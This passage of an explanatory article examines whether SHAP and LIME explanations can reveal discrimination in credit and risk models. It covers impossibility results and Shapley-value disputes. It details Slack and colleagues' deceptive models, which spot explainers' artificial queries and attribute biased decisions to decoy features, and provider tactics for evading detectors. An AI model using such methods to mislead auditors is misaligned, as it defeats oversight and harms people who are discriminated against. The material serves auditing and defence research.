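The usual version of SHAP, which uses background data, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input. The theorems don't cover LIME or the version of SHAP that uses conditional expectations, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for the latter.

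### No better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of a score as a hypothesis test. In the lender's case, the null hypothesis might be that a higher income raises this applicant's rating, and the alternative that it lowers it. An auditor sees the scores $\Phi$ and applies some rule $h$, where $h(\Phi)$ is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. If $\mathcal{F}_0$ and $\mathcal{F}_1$ are the sets of models for which each hypothesis is true, the rule's quality depends on

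$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f)).$$

These are the auditor's chances of being right in the worst case under each hypothesis. An auditor who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, and one who always rejects gets 0 and 1. Any such guess makes the two add up to exactly 1. The main theorem is that, for a complete and linear method and a rich enough class of models, no rule can do better:

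$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1 .$$

In the income example, the auditor sees a score of 1 under both models and so rejects with the same probability, say 0.7. The auditor is then right 70% of the time for $g$ and 30% of the time for $f$.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result by choosing any behaviour in a small window around the applicant and any score, then building a model that has both. Outside the window, the model continues along a straight line whose slope they can adjust. Changing the slope changes the average output on the baseline data, so by completeness the score must change too. They can therefore pick a slope that gives the desired score without changing the model's behaviour near the applicant.

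This construction also shows the theorem's limits. Some baseline inputs must lie outside the window, which is nearly always true. The class of models must include piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do. Linear models are too simple for the theorem to apply, and their scores do show how each feature matters. The feature must also have a continuous range, or at least more than a few values, so the theorem does not cover a protected attribute with two values.

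"No better than guessing" describes the worst case, and a score could still be a good guide to most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at an average. They take the models $ax^n - x$, draw $a$ from a standard normal distribution, and compare the sign of the score at $x = 1$ with the sign of the slope there. They conclude that the signs disagree for between 25% and 50% of models. But their proof tacitly assumes that the baseline inputs average zero, and the result can fail when they don't. With $n = 2$ and every baseline input at 0.75, which their stated conditions allow, the signs disagree for only about 2.5% of models.

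### What happened with trained networks

The experiments are better evidence about practice. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and computed scores for 20 test inputs per network.

They established the truth by brute force. For each input and feature, they made 20 copies with the feature moved up or down by as much as 10% of its range, and recorded the outputs. They then asked whether the scores could predict two things:

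- **Recourse:** would increasing the feature raise the output more than decreasing it?
- **Sensitivity:** does moving the feature change the output by an unusually large amount, more than in 80% of a set of comparison cases?

They tried 40 cut-offs for the scores and plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method performed close to random guessing.

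LIME's advantage makes sense, because both questions concern small changes near one input, and LIME's samples in these tests came from near that input. SHAP compares the input with baseline data that may be far away. The tests left out categorical features, so they don't measure how well either method detects the use of race.

People draw the kind of conclusion these results undermine. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of entry criteria for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival measure.

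### Asking the question directly

An auditor who knows exactly what to ask can often skip the attribution. Suppose the question is whether raising one feature by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the auditor knows that the output never changes faster than some rate $L$. If the output does move that far, it must be away from its starting value over a stretch of at least $\varepsilon/L$. A random query in the range hits this stretch with probability at least $\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, so $n$ queries find the change with probability at least

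$$1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n .$$

For a 1% change in output, a 5% change in the feature and $L = 1$, eleven queries give a 91% chance of success with no false alarms. Bilodeau and colleagues use $2\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$ in their formula, which is too optimistic if the output peaks at the edge of the range. The difference grows quickly with the number of features. For ten features changed together, they estimate that roughly 20,000 queries are enough for a 90% chance, but a peak in the far corner would require more than 22 million.

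Brute force therefore takes many queries for vague or many-sided questions and very few for narrow ones, such as the two-query check on a single applicant. No attribution method can give a better answer than that check, and SHAP's default settings use about a thousand times as many queries to give a less direct one.

### When an explanation narrows things down

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a score can answer a particular question. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) addresses the broader question of whether an explanation reveals anything substantial about the model.

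They start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the recipient considers possible. Learning the model's output for one applicant leaves the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ of models that give that output. Learning the explanation as well leaves the smaller set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ of models that also fit the explanation. Ruling out a few odd models isn't enough for them. They call an explanation *informative* only if

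$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}),$$

where $R_n$ is the *Rademacher complexity*, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. To compute it, draw $n$ random inputs, label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and see how closely the best function in the class can match the labels. $R_n$ is the average match over many such draws. If the remaining models can fit random labels as well as before, the explanation has left the recipient with just as many possibilities for the rest of the model's behaviour.

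Whether an explanation passes this test depends on what the recipient already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Informative for | Not informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions with bounded slopes that also change at a bounded rate | All differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1 |
| SHAP with background data | Decision trees up to a fixed depth $K$ | Decision trees of any depth |
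| Anchor that holds less than 100% of the time | Decision trees up to depth $K$ | Decision trees of any depth |
| Anchor that holds 100% of the time and covers a positive share of inputs | Decision trees of any depth | – |
| Counterfactual that is just some input with a different decision | Decision trees up to depth $K$; functions with a bounded rate of change, if the recipient also learns the output at the counterfactual | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions |
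| Counterfactual that is provably the closest one | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions | – |

The analysis uses the gradient in place of LIME, which approximates the gradient when the neighbourhood is small. The positive results hold for SHAP and imperfect anchors once $n$ is large enough, and for ordinary counterfactuals on trees once $n$ is at least $2^K - 1$. They assume continuously distributed numerical features (formally, features with a probability density), so they do not directly cover a yes/no attribute.

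Limiting the slopes is not enough to make a gradient informative, because a model that stays very close to a straight line can still have almost any slope within the limit at a single point. One remedy is to also require explanations to be what Günther and colleagues call *locally stable*. Such an explanation comes with a radius $r$ and a constant $\delta$ such that, for any two inputs within $r$ of the applicant, the explanations differ by at most $\delta$ times the distance between the inputs. Locally stable gradients are informative for all differentiable functions with bounded slopes. But someone has to vouch for the stability, which is itself a claim about infinitely many inputs.

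If an anchor such as "income above £60,000 and no past defaults" were perfect, meaning that it fixed the decision 100% of the time whatever the applicant's race, the model's decisions would satisfy the lender's rule for everyone the anchor covers, except possibly in cases of zero probability. But sampling alone cannot establish that an anchor is perfect.

"Informative" is a weak requirement, since any reduction in complexity satisfies it. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet measure how much an explanation reveals, or how simple a model must be before an explanation is useful in practice. They still conclude that current local explanations are hard to justify for auditing or regulation unless the developer also discloses something about the model's simplicity or stability. They add that the negative results also hold when the recipient gets many such explanations.

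### The dispute over irrelevant features

A separate criticism is that Shapley values do not measure importance even when computed exactly. It relies on *sufficient feature sets*, which are sets of features whose values fix the model's output whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

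*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) opened the dispute with cases in which irrelevant features scored higher than relevant ones, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gave a general way of constructing them. One of the simplest cases comes from Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. It has two yes/no features, and it translates easily into a lender that sets credit limits, in thousands of pounds, from a protected attribute and home ownership:

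| | Doesn't own a home | Owns a home |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 0 | 4 |
| **Group B** | 3 | 3 |

Take a homeowner in group B, whose limit is 3, and suppose the background data contain all four kinds of applicant equally often. The average limit is 2.5 with nothing known, 3 for group B, 3.5 for homeowners, and 3 with both facts known. The scores are

$$\phi_{\text{group}} = \tfrac12(3 - 2.5) + \tfrac12(3 - 3.5) = 0, \qquad \phi_{\text{home}} = \tfrac12(3.5 - 2.5) + \tfrac12(3 - 3) = 0.5 .$$

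The limit is attributed entirely to home ownership, with none assigned to the protected attribute. But home ownership makes no difference to anyone in group B. The protected attribute alone fixes the limit at £3,000, and changing that attribute would raise the limit to £4,000.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked every yes/no function of four yes/no features except the two that always give the same answer. In 62% of these 65,534 functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input. The problem was less common for individual decisions, occurring in 10% of all function-input pairs. A relevant feature scored exactly zero in 4% of pairs, and an irrelevant feature had the largest score in 0.16%. These percentages are for all possible functions of this kind, and trained models may be quite different.

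Huang and Marques-Silva argue that an irrelevant feature should have no importance, so a score that gives it some will mislead decision-makers. This is their reply to a defence of SHAP they anticipate, the obvious one that relevance and Shapley scores measure different things.

In the credit-limit example, learning that an applicant owns a home raises the expected limit from 2.5 to 3.5 if the group is unknown, and SHAP correctly includes this effect. The example is also consistent with the rule that an unused feature must score zero, because the model uses home ownership for group A. But many users want to know which feature determined *this* person's limit, and for that the scores point to the wrong one.

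The critics have since turned to repairing Shapley scores. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue that the flaws lie in the current definition of SHAP scores, and propose a new definition with a practical way to estimate the resulting scores. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) discusses other alternatives, including indices that political scientists use to measure voting power. In the conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) called rigorous explanation with LIME or SHAP a myth but presented a corrected method, nuSHAP.

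Lundberg and Lee's theorem leaves the value function $v(S)$ open, and changing it can remove the conflict. Suppose $v(S)$ is 1 if the features in $S$ are sufficient for the decision and 0 if they aren't. In the credit-limit example, the group alone is sufficient and home ownership alone isn't, so the group scores 1 and home ownership scores 0. With this choice, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. But features are sufficient only if every application that shares their values gets the same decision, so computing the score exactly requires the kind of proof that an auditor hoped to get from it.

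### What a zero for race shows

If the score is computed exactly, with missing features filled in from background data, an attribute that the model ignores scores zero, as in the small lender example. A non-zero score for race therefore proves that the model uses race for some combination of features. The conditional version of SHAP doesn't support this conclusion, because it can give a high score to a feature that the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

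A score of zero proves much less. Suppose a form asks for the applicant's group and three yes/no answers. The model approves people in group B if their three answers are all the same, and people in group A if their answers are not all the same. Changing only the group reverses the decision for every possible applicant, so the model breaks the lender's rule in every case.

Now compute the score for a group B applicant who answered yes three times, with all 16 possible profiles as background data. Learning the group changes the expected output by −¼ if none of the answers is known, by −¼ if one is known, by 0 if two are known, and by +½ if all three are known. SHAP gives each of these four stages a total weight of ¼, so

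$$\phi_{\text{group}} = \tfrac14\left(-\tfrac14\right) + \tfrac14\left(-\tfrac14\right) + \tfrac14(0) + \tfrac14\left(\tfrac12\right) = 0 .$$

The effects in different contexts cancel out, and nobody had to design the model to deceive the explainer for this to happen.

LIME can miss the same violation. If it uses all 16 profiles, straight-line distance and no complexity penalty, its coefficient for the group depends on the neighbourhood width $\sigma$. The coefficient is 0.89 at $\sigma = 0.5$, about zero at $\sigma = 0.87$, and −0.48 at $\sigma = 2$. An honest auditor could pick any of these widths.

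Looking at more applicants helps in this example, because the group's SHAP score is zero for only four of the 16 profiles and ⅓ or −⅓ for the other twelve. Practitioners already commonly average the absolute scores over many inputs and, according to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), typically discard features whose average is small.

Even an average of exactly zero may not establish the lender's rule if features are correlated. Suppose everyone in group A lives in the south, everyone in group B lives in the north, and the two groups are the same size. The model approves anyone who fits this pattern and rejects anyone else, so it approves every current applicant. For each of them, learning the group lowers the expected output by ½ if the region is unknown and raises it by ½ if the region is known, so the score for group is zero for everyone. But the model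 would reject an applicant from group B who lived in the south, and would approve the same applicant if they were in group A.

Exact SHAP scores of zero for every possible application prove that the model ignores the attribute if the background data treat the features as independent and include every possible combination of them. Under these assumptions, SHAP splits the model into uncorrelated parts, one for each set of interacting features, and divides each part equally among its features. The attribute's total share can be zero for every application only if every part that involves it is zero. Flipping the attribute on every application proves the same thing with less work.

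The other assumption is that the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. The score for a two-valued attribute is then the difference between its two possible contributions, multiplied by the share of the background data that has the other value. If both values occur in the background data, a single score of exactly zero proves that the attribute doesn't affect the output for anyone. Flipping the attribute on a single application and getting the same output would prove it too. Both proofs depend on knowing that the model is additive.

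## Can a model be built so that LIME and SHAP misreport it?

It can. Slack and colleagues built models that based their decisions on race or sex alone, and in most test cases LIME and SHAP attributed the decision to another feature. The researchers exploited a weakness in how both methods choose their queries. Several research groups have since tried to fix this weakness, with mixed results.

### Applications nobody would submit

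Most of the applications that LIME and SHAP send to a model are artificial, and neither method checks whether they make sense as a whole. Suppose the lender's applicant is 23 and has spent two years in the current job. SHAP might combine that age with the job history of a 60-year-old from the background data, and so query the model about a 23-year-old with 35 years in the same job. LIME's random noise might produce someone with −0.4 past defaults. Such applications are *off-distribution* inputs, which are unlike those the model receives in use.

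This is a problem even when the provider is honest. Nothing in training makes a model handle impossible applicants sensibly, so its answers to them could be almost anything. The scores that explain a real decision depend partly on those answers, so they can be arbitrary too, as Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rule of Thumb*.

Slack and colleagues plotted real records of criminal defendants together with the artificial inputs LIME made by perturbing them. They used principal component analysis, a standard way of reducing many features to two dimensions. The two sets of points fell in visibly different places. Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020) made a similar plot in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* and noticed that LIME's samples form a compact cloud, whereas the real data have a long tail.

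A model can also distinguish realistic inputs from off-distribution ones. Slack and colleagues' deceptive models made discriminatory predictions on realistic inputs and innocuous predictions on off-distribution ones. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars ran cleanly only when their software detected a test.

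### The experiment

Slack and colleagues used three datasets. COMPAS, named after a risk-scoring tool used in American courts, covers 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. For each dataset, they started from a biased model that used only the protected attribute: race for the defendants, the white share of the population for the communities, and sex for the loan applicants.

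The deceptive versions of these models steered the explanations towards a *decoy*, an innocuous feature to which the explanations would wrongly attribute the decisions. For the first two datasets, Slack and colleagues added one or two random features as decoys. For German Credit, they used an existing feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income. They then explained the decisions on the tenth of the records they had held back for testing.

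| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME ranked the decoy first (one decoy) | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP did not rank the protected attribute first (one decoy) | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP did not rank the protected attribute first (two decoys) | 67% | 71% | – |
| Same decision as the openly biased model, version made to fool LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same decision as the openly biased model, version made to fool SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

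LIME almost completely failed to reveal the bias. For one defendant, it gave race a coefficient of −0.42 when explaining the openly biased model. When explaining the deceptive version, it gave race 0 and the decoy feature 0.42. With two decoys, the decoys ranked first and second for nearly every test case, and the protected attribute ranked third about as often as any other feature.

The SHAP figures look nearly as bad, but they matter less to an auditor who explains more than one decision. On COMPAS with one decoy, SHAP still ranked race first for 16% of the test cases, or about 100 defendants. An auditor who picked 20 cases at random would have a 97% chance of seeing race ranked first at least once. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also argue that a few accurate explanations would be enough to make an auditor suspicious. By that standard, the deception fully worked in only one SHAP test, Communities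 and Crime with one decoy.

### Why SHAP held up better

According to Slack and colleagues, SHAP is more resistant to manipulation than LIME because of local accuracy, the requirement that the scores account for the model's real output. LIME has no such requirement. It fits its line to thousands of artificial applications, so the real decision has little influence on the result.

A simplified case shows how much local accuracy helps. Suppose a lender's form has ten features, including race and one decoy. The model approves a real applicant (an output of 1) because of race, although the decoy points to rejection. It recognises every artificial application and decides it from the decoy alone. Its average output on the background data is 0.5. Local accuracy requires SHAP's scores for the applicant to add up to the model's output minus that average, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

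The output reaches 1 only when the last missing feature arrives and completes the real application. Each feature comes last in a tenth of the possible orders. For the nine features other than the decoy, the last step raises the output from 0 to 1, and earlier steps change nothing, so each scores 0.1. The decoy raises the output by 0.5 if it comes last and lowers it by 0.5 otherwise, which gives

$$\phi_{\text{decoy}} = \tfrac{1}{10}(0.5) + \tfrac{9}{10}(-0.5) = -0.4 .$$

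The total is 9 × 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.5, as it should be. SHAP's scores show that the decoy can't account for the decision, but race scores no higher than years in the current job. If the decoy had pointed to approval, it would have scored 0.5 and race 0.

Race ranked first in some of the real tests partly because the models did not recognise every artificial application. A second decoy also makes SHAP more likely to rank race first, because SHAP divides the importance between the two decoys, so race needs a smaller score to outrank them.

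### The decisions stayed biased

On real data, the models built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions as the openly biased ones. The COMPAS version labelled every African-American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. An auditor who compared outcomes by race, without the explanations, would have found high-risk rates of 100% and 0%.

The models built to fool SHAP did not always reproduce the biased decisions they were meant to hide. SHAP's artificial applications keep many of the applicant's real values, which makes them harder to tell from real ones, and the models sometimes misclassified a real case as artificial. On Communities and Crime, the deceptive model's output differed from the openly biased model's in a quarter of the test cases. But Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) found less disagreement when they reproduced the models in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc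 Explainers*. Their Communities and Crime versions agreed with the biased model at least 97% of the time.

Fooling LIME and SHAP depends on the model's ability to tell artificial inputs from real ones. Slack and colleagues varied how well the COMPAS models could do this, measured by the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection and falls with both missed artificial inputs and false alarms. When detection was poor, LIME and SHAP both ranked race first. LIME continued to do so until the F1 score reached about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to misreport the models at about 0.45 but got worse gradually, and hiding race completely required very accurate detection.

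Changing the explainers' settings didn't expose the deception. The COMPAS models still fooled LIME when Slack and colleagues changed the neighbourhood width or the distance measure, and still fooled SHAP when they summarised the background data with 5 or 15 typical records instead of 10. Using all zeros as the background made the deception more effective. Switching explainers worked better, since models built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

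### Do the results replicate?

The LIME result is well supported. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja ran five versions of the experiment with ordinary LIME, which ranked the protected attribute first in at most 10% of cases in each. In *SHLIME* (2025), Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues reran the COMPAS experiment, largely with the original code, and got nearly identical results.

The replications got different results for SHAP. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found that it ranked the protected attribute first in 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the dataset and the number of decoys. Rawal and colleagues ran ten experiments, five with models made to fool LIME and five with models made to fool SHAP. In nine of them, the explainer ranked the protected attribute first at most 5% of the time. In the tenth, it still ranked a decoy first more often than the protected attribute.

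These studies used the same datasets as the original, and their models followed very simple rules. They are good evidence that LIME and SHAP can both miss even the crudest discrimination, but much weaker evidence about how easily a bank could hide a modest bias in an ordinary credit model. Such a model might be harder to build, but there would also be less bias to hide.

### Looking for signs of deception

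Carmichael and Scheirer's defence looks for answers that are out of place. The auditor first collects realistic applications and records the model's decision on each. For any further application, the auditor finds its nearest neighbours in this collection and computes

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}} + d_{\text{other}}},$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours that got the same decision, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours that got the opposite one. Suppose the model approves an application whose approved neighbours are at distance 1 and whose rejected neighbours are at distance 3. Its score is 0.75, and nothing looks wrong. With the distances reversed, the score is 0.25, and the approval looks odd.

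A deceptive model should give many odd answers to the explainer's artificial applications and few to realistic ones. The auditor therefore plots the cumulative distribution of scores for each group and measures the difference in area under the two curves. Carmichael and Scheirer tried this on three models without the deception and five with it, once for each explainer:

| Explainer | Difference without deception | Difference with deception | Cut-offs that separate them |
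|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.12 |

The SHAP result is encouraging. For LIME, the defence works only if the auditor picks a cut-off between 0.11 and 0.12. Carmichael and Scheirer found that range by looking at the same models, and an auditor who had to choose in advance would need some luck to pick a value within it. The models were also simple rules, so the test doesn't show how often the defence would wrongly flag an honest but complicated model for behaving erratically on impossible applicants.

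The auditor can also use these scores to repair an explanation, by discarding artificial applications with suspiciously low scores and generating new ones until there are enough. Carmichael and Scheirer measured the improvement by correlating each explanation's ranking of the features with the features that the model used. For LIME on COMPAS with two decoys, the deception cut this correlation from 0.31 to 0.10, and the repair brought it back to 0.31. For SHAP, the deception cut it from 0.29 to 0.24, and the repair raised it to 0.26.

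The method needs only the model's decisions, and on COMPAS it worked almost as well with a tenth of the data. But the auditor has to find realistic applications, which can be expensive. Carmichael and Scheirer also recommend spacing out the queries so that the provider doesn't become suspicious.

They tested the defence only against Slack and colleagues' original deception, and did not consider a provider who deceives only occasionally. In *Crushing the Evidence*, Kumar and Kasyap (2026) report that a provider who adapted to this detector evaded it, though their models concealed a planted trigger rather than a reliance on race alone.

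### Making the queries more realistic

Another approach is to stop querying the model about impossible applicants. Saito and colleagues replaced LIME's random noise with artificial records generated by one neural network, while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. The second network also discards the least convincing records before LIME uses the rest.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried three other generators in both LIME and SHAP. The best overall builds artificial records by following paths through randomly chosen decision trees, which preserves many of the relationships between features.

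Both papers include a much harder test, in which the provider knows which generator the auditor uses and has prepared the deceptive model for it. The table gives the share of test cases in which the explainer correctly ranked the protected attribute first. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's figures are for the tree-based generator and one decoy.

| Defence | Dataset | Usual sampling | Realistic sampling | Realistic sampling, provider prepared |
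|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, Saito and colleagues | COMPAS | 0% | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| | German Credit | 0% | 60.8% | 28.8% |
| | Communities and Crime | 0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| LIME, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja | COMPAS | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| | German Credit | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| | Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SHAP, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja | COMPAS | 42.6% | 92.9% | 20.2% |
| | German Credit | 9.9% | 28.0% | 0% |
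| | Communities and Crime | 18.0% | 23.5% | 0% |

With LIME, realistic sampling works very well on COMPAS, even against a prepared provider. It mostly fails on Communities and Crime, which has about 100 features. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators miss strict relationships in the data, such as population shares that must add up to 100%, while the deceptive model learns them. Saito and colleagues' results on this dataset are better if the auditor reads further down the list of features. The protected attribute was among the top ten in 84% of cases, and in 83% when the provider had prepared.

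With SHAP, preparation undid most of the benefit. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest this is because SHAP still mixes real values with generated ones, which can produce an implausible applicant even if both sources are realistic.

The choice of generator matters a great deal. Against the original deception, another of their generators, based on a different kind of neural network, enabled LIME to rank the protected attribute first in every COMPAS and German Credit case, so a test of that deception alone would have shown complete success. When the provider prepared for that generator and used one decoy, LIME never ranked the attribute first on either dataset.

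Providers can also prepare for a different sampling method from the one the auditor uses. When Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja prepared the one-decoy models for their third generator but explained them with ordinary LIME, LIME ranked the protected attribute first at least 99% of the time on all three datasets. Auditors therefore have good reason to keep their sampling method secret, or to use several. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja did not test a provider who had prepared for several generators at once.

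They also tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by averaging many randomly sampled changes in output instead of fitting a regression. With its usual sampling, and against models built to fool it, IME ranked the protected attribute first in 77% of cases on COMPAS and 67% on German Credit, both with one decoy, but in only 7.5% on Communities and Crime.

Carmichael and Scheirer describe three more methods that weaken the original deception by changing how the explainer samples. NeighborhoodSHAP uses background data from near the applicant, and EMaP perturbs inputs in directions that better preserve the shape of the data. In CLIME, an expert specifies which combinations of values are possible.

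### Ignoring implausible applicants

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, go further and change what SHAP measures. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses only the model's behaviour inside a chosen region of plausible inputs, such as where the data are dense enough. A provider therefore cannot affect the scores by changing how the model behaves outside that region.

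The auditor has to find the region first, and Rawal and colleagues object that estimating where data are dense can be harder than the classification problem the model solves. Also, as with the conditional version of SHAP, a non-zero score for race no longer proves that the model uses race.

Suppose again that everyone in group A lives in the south, everyone in group B lives in the north, and the groups are the same size. A lender approves southerners and ignores the group. If the plausible region contains only the combinations that occur, then learning that an applicant is in group A rules out the north and raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Learning the region does the same. For a southern applicant in group A, the score for the group is

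$$\phi_{\text{group}} = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25,$$

and the region gets 0.25 too. The lender's rule holds, but half the credit goes to an attribute that the model never reads. An auditor who uses this kind of defence would have to confirm any non-zero score by flipping the attribute.

### Combining the two explainers

LIME and SHAP fail in different ways as detection improves. Chauhan and colleagues tried to exploit this difference with SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score.

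On COMPAS, SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the deceptive model's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually. The researchers conclude that SHLIME is more reliable than LIME or SHAP alone. But they tested it on one dataset, with detectors made for LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair without a detector made for the combination.

Multiplying the scores also seems an odd way to find hidden bias, because if either explainer's score for race is zero, the product is zero however high the other score is. Slack and colleagues found that models made to fool LIME usually fail to fool SHAP, so an auditor would learn more by reading the two explanations separately and investigating any disagreement.

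### Using recorded decisions instead of queries

Rawal and colleagues avoid artificial inputs altogether. Their method, Rule of Thumb, uses only decisions that the model has already made about real people. It looks for one function $h_j$ per feature such that, for any subset $J$ of the features,

$$f(x) \approx \sigma\Bigl(G + \sum_{j \in J} h_j(x_j)\Bigr).$$

Here $G$ is a constant, the best guess when nothing is known, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. During fitting, the method repeatedly hides random features, so the functions have to predict reasonably well from those that remain. The score $h_j(x_j)$ is roughly how much someone should revise their guess about the decision after learning that feature $j$ has the value $x_j$.

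In the ten experiments where LIME and SHAP did so badly, Rule of Thumb ranked the protected attribute first more than 89% of the time, and in six of them it always did. It works because it uses only the decisions on real people, which the deception leaves biased. Rawal and colleagues tested it only against the original deception, but a provider would find it hard to adapt the deception without discriminating less or falsifying the records.

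Rule of Thumb measures which features predict a decision, though, not which ones the model uses. A lender that relies on postcode could comply with a rule against using race and still get a high score for race. Rawal and colleagues count it as an advantage that the method can score features the model never received. In one test, a language model filtered job applicants using only their résumés, and the researchers included each applicant's race, gender and politics in the explanation.

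A low score isn't conclusive either. Suppose a lender approves homeowners in group A and non-homeowners in group B, and half of each group own their homes. Flipping the protected attribute would reverse every decision. But neither group nor home ownership alone helps predict the decision, so the additive formula scores both at zero.

### How far a defence can limit hidden bias

More realistic queries make deception expensive, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let $B$ be the set of applications on which the model discriminates. Write $P(B)$ for the share of real applications in this set and $Q(B)$ for the share of the explainer's artificial ones. Then

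$$P(B) \le Q(B) + d, \qquad d = \max_S \bigl|P(S) - Q(S)\bigr| ,$$

where $d$ is the largest difference between the two shares for any set $S$ of applications. If the model never discriminates on an artificial application, then $Q(B) = 0$ and it can discriminate on at most a share $d$ of real ones.

For ordinary LIME, this is no constraint. In Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, the deceptive models distinguished real inputs from LIME's artificial ones with 99% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds. An accuracy of $a$ implies that $d$ is at least $2a - 1$, so here $d$ is at least 0.98. For SHAP, the accuracy was between 71% and 85%, which gives a lower bound on $d$ of between 0.42 and 0.70.

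A better generator reduces $d$, and the provider must then either let the bias show in the explanations or discriminate against fewer people. In Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's tests of LIME on COMPAS with one decoy, a model prepared for LIME's ordinary sampling used its biased rule on 98% of real defendants. A model prepared for the tree-based generator used the rule on only 54%, and LIME with that generator still ranked race first every time. A stricter version, which used the rule only when it gave a case at least a 70% probability of being real, applied it to 14% of defendants.

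The calculation assumes that the model evaluates each application on its own. A provider who monitors queries might notice thousands of similar applications arriving together, even if each one is realistic. This is why Carmichael and Scheirer's advice to space them out matters.

Even with a very good generator, some discrimination can stay hidden. If $d = 0.001$, a lender could discriminate on one application in a thousand without any artificial application revealing it. Nobody can establish from a finite sample that $d$ is exactly zero. Even if it were, the explainer's queries would be draws from the real distribution, which could give an auditor a statistical bound but not a certificate.

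The two-model argument establishes that there is a limit to what any post-hoc method can guarantee. Popoola and Sheppard draw this conclusion from attacks like Slack and colleagues', but the attacks alone don't establish it, because a better defence might defeat each of them. The two-model argument covers anything computed from an incomplete set of the model's answers, provided the auditor knows nothing else about the model. This includes defences that filter the answers, generate better inputs or read the answers from old records.

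## Can outsiders check the explanations a provider supplies?

Most loan applicants cannot run LIME or SHAP on the model used to assess them. The lender computes the explanation and sends it to them, often because the law requires one.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble, which has less legal force. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) expected that the EU's highest court would have to settle the question.

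The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case.

According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. One suitable way might be to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. Giving her an algorithm is not enough, because it isn't concise or intelligible. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed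 information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

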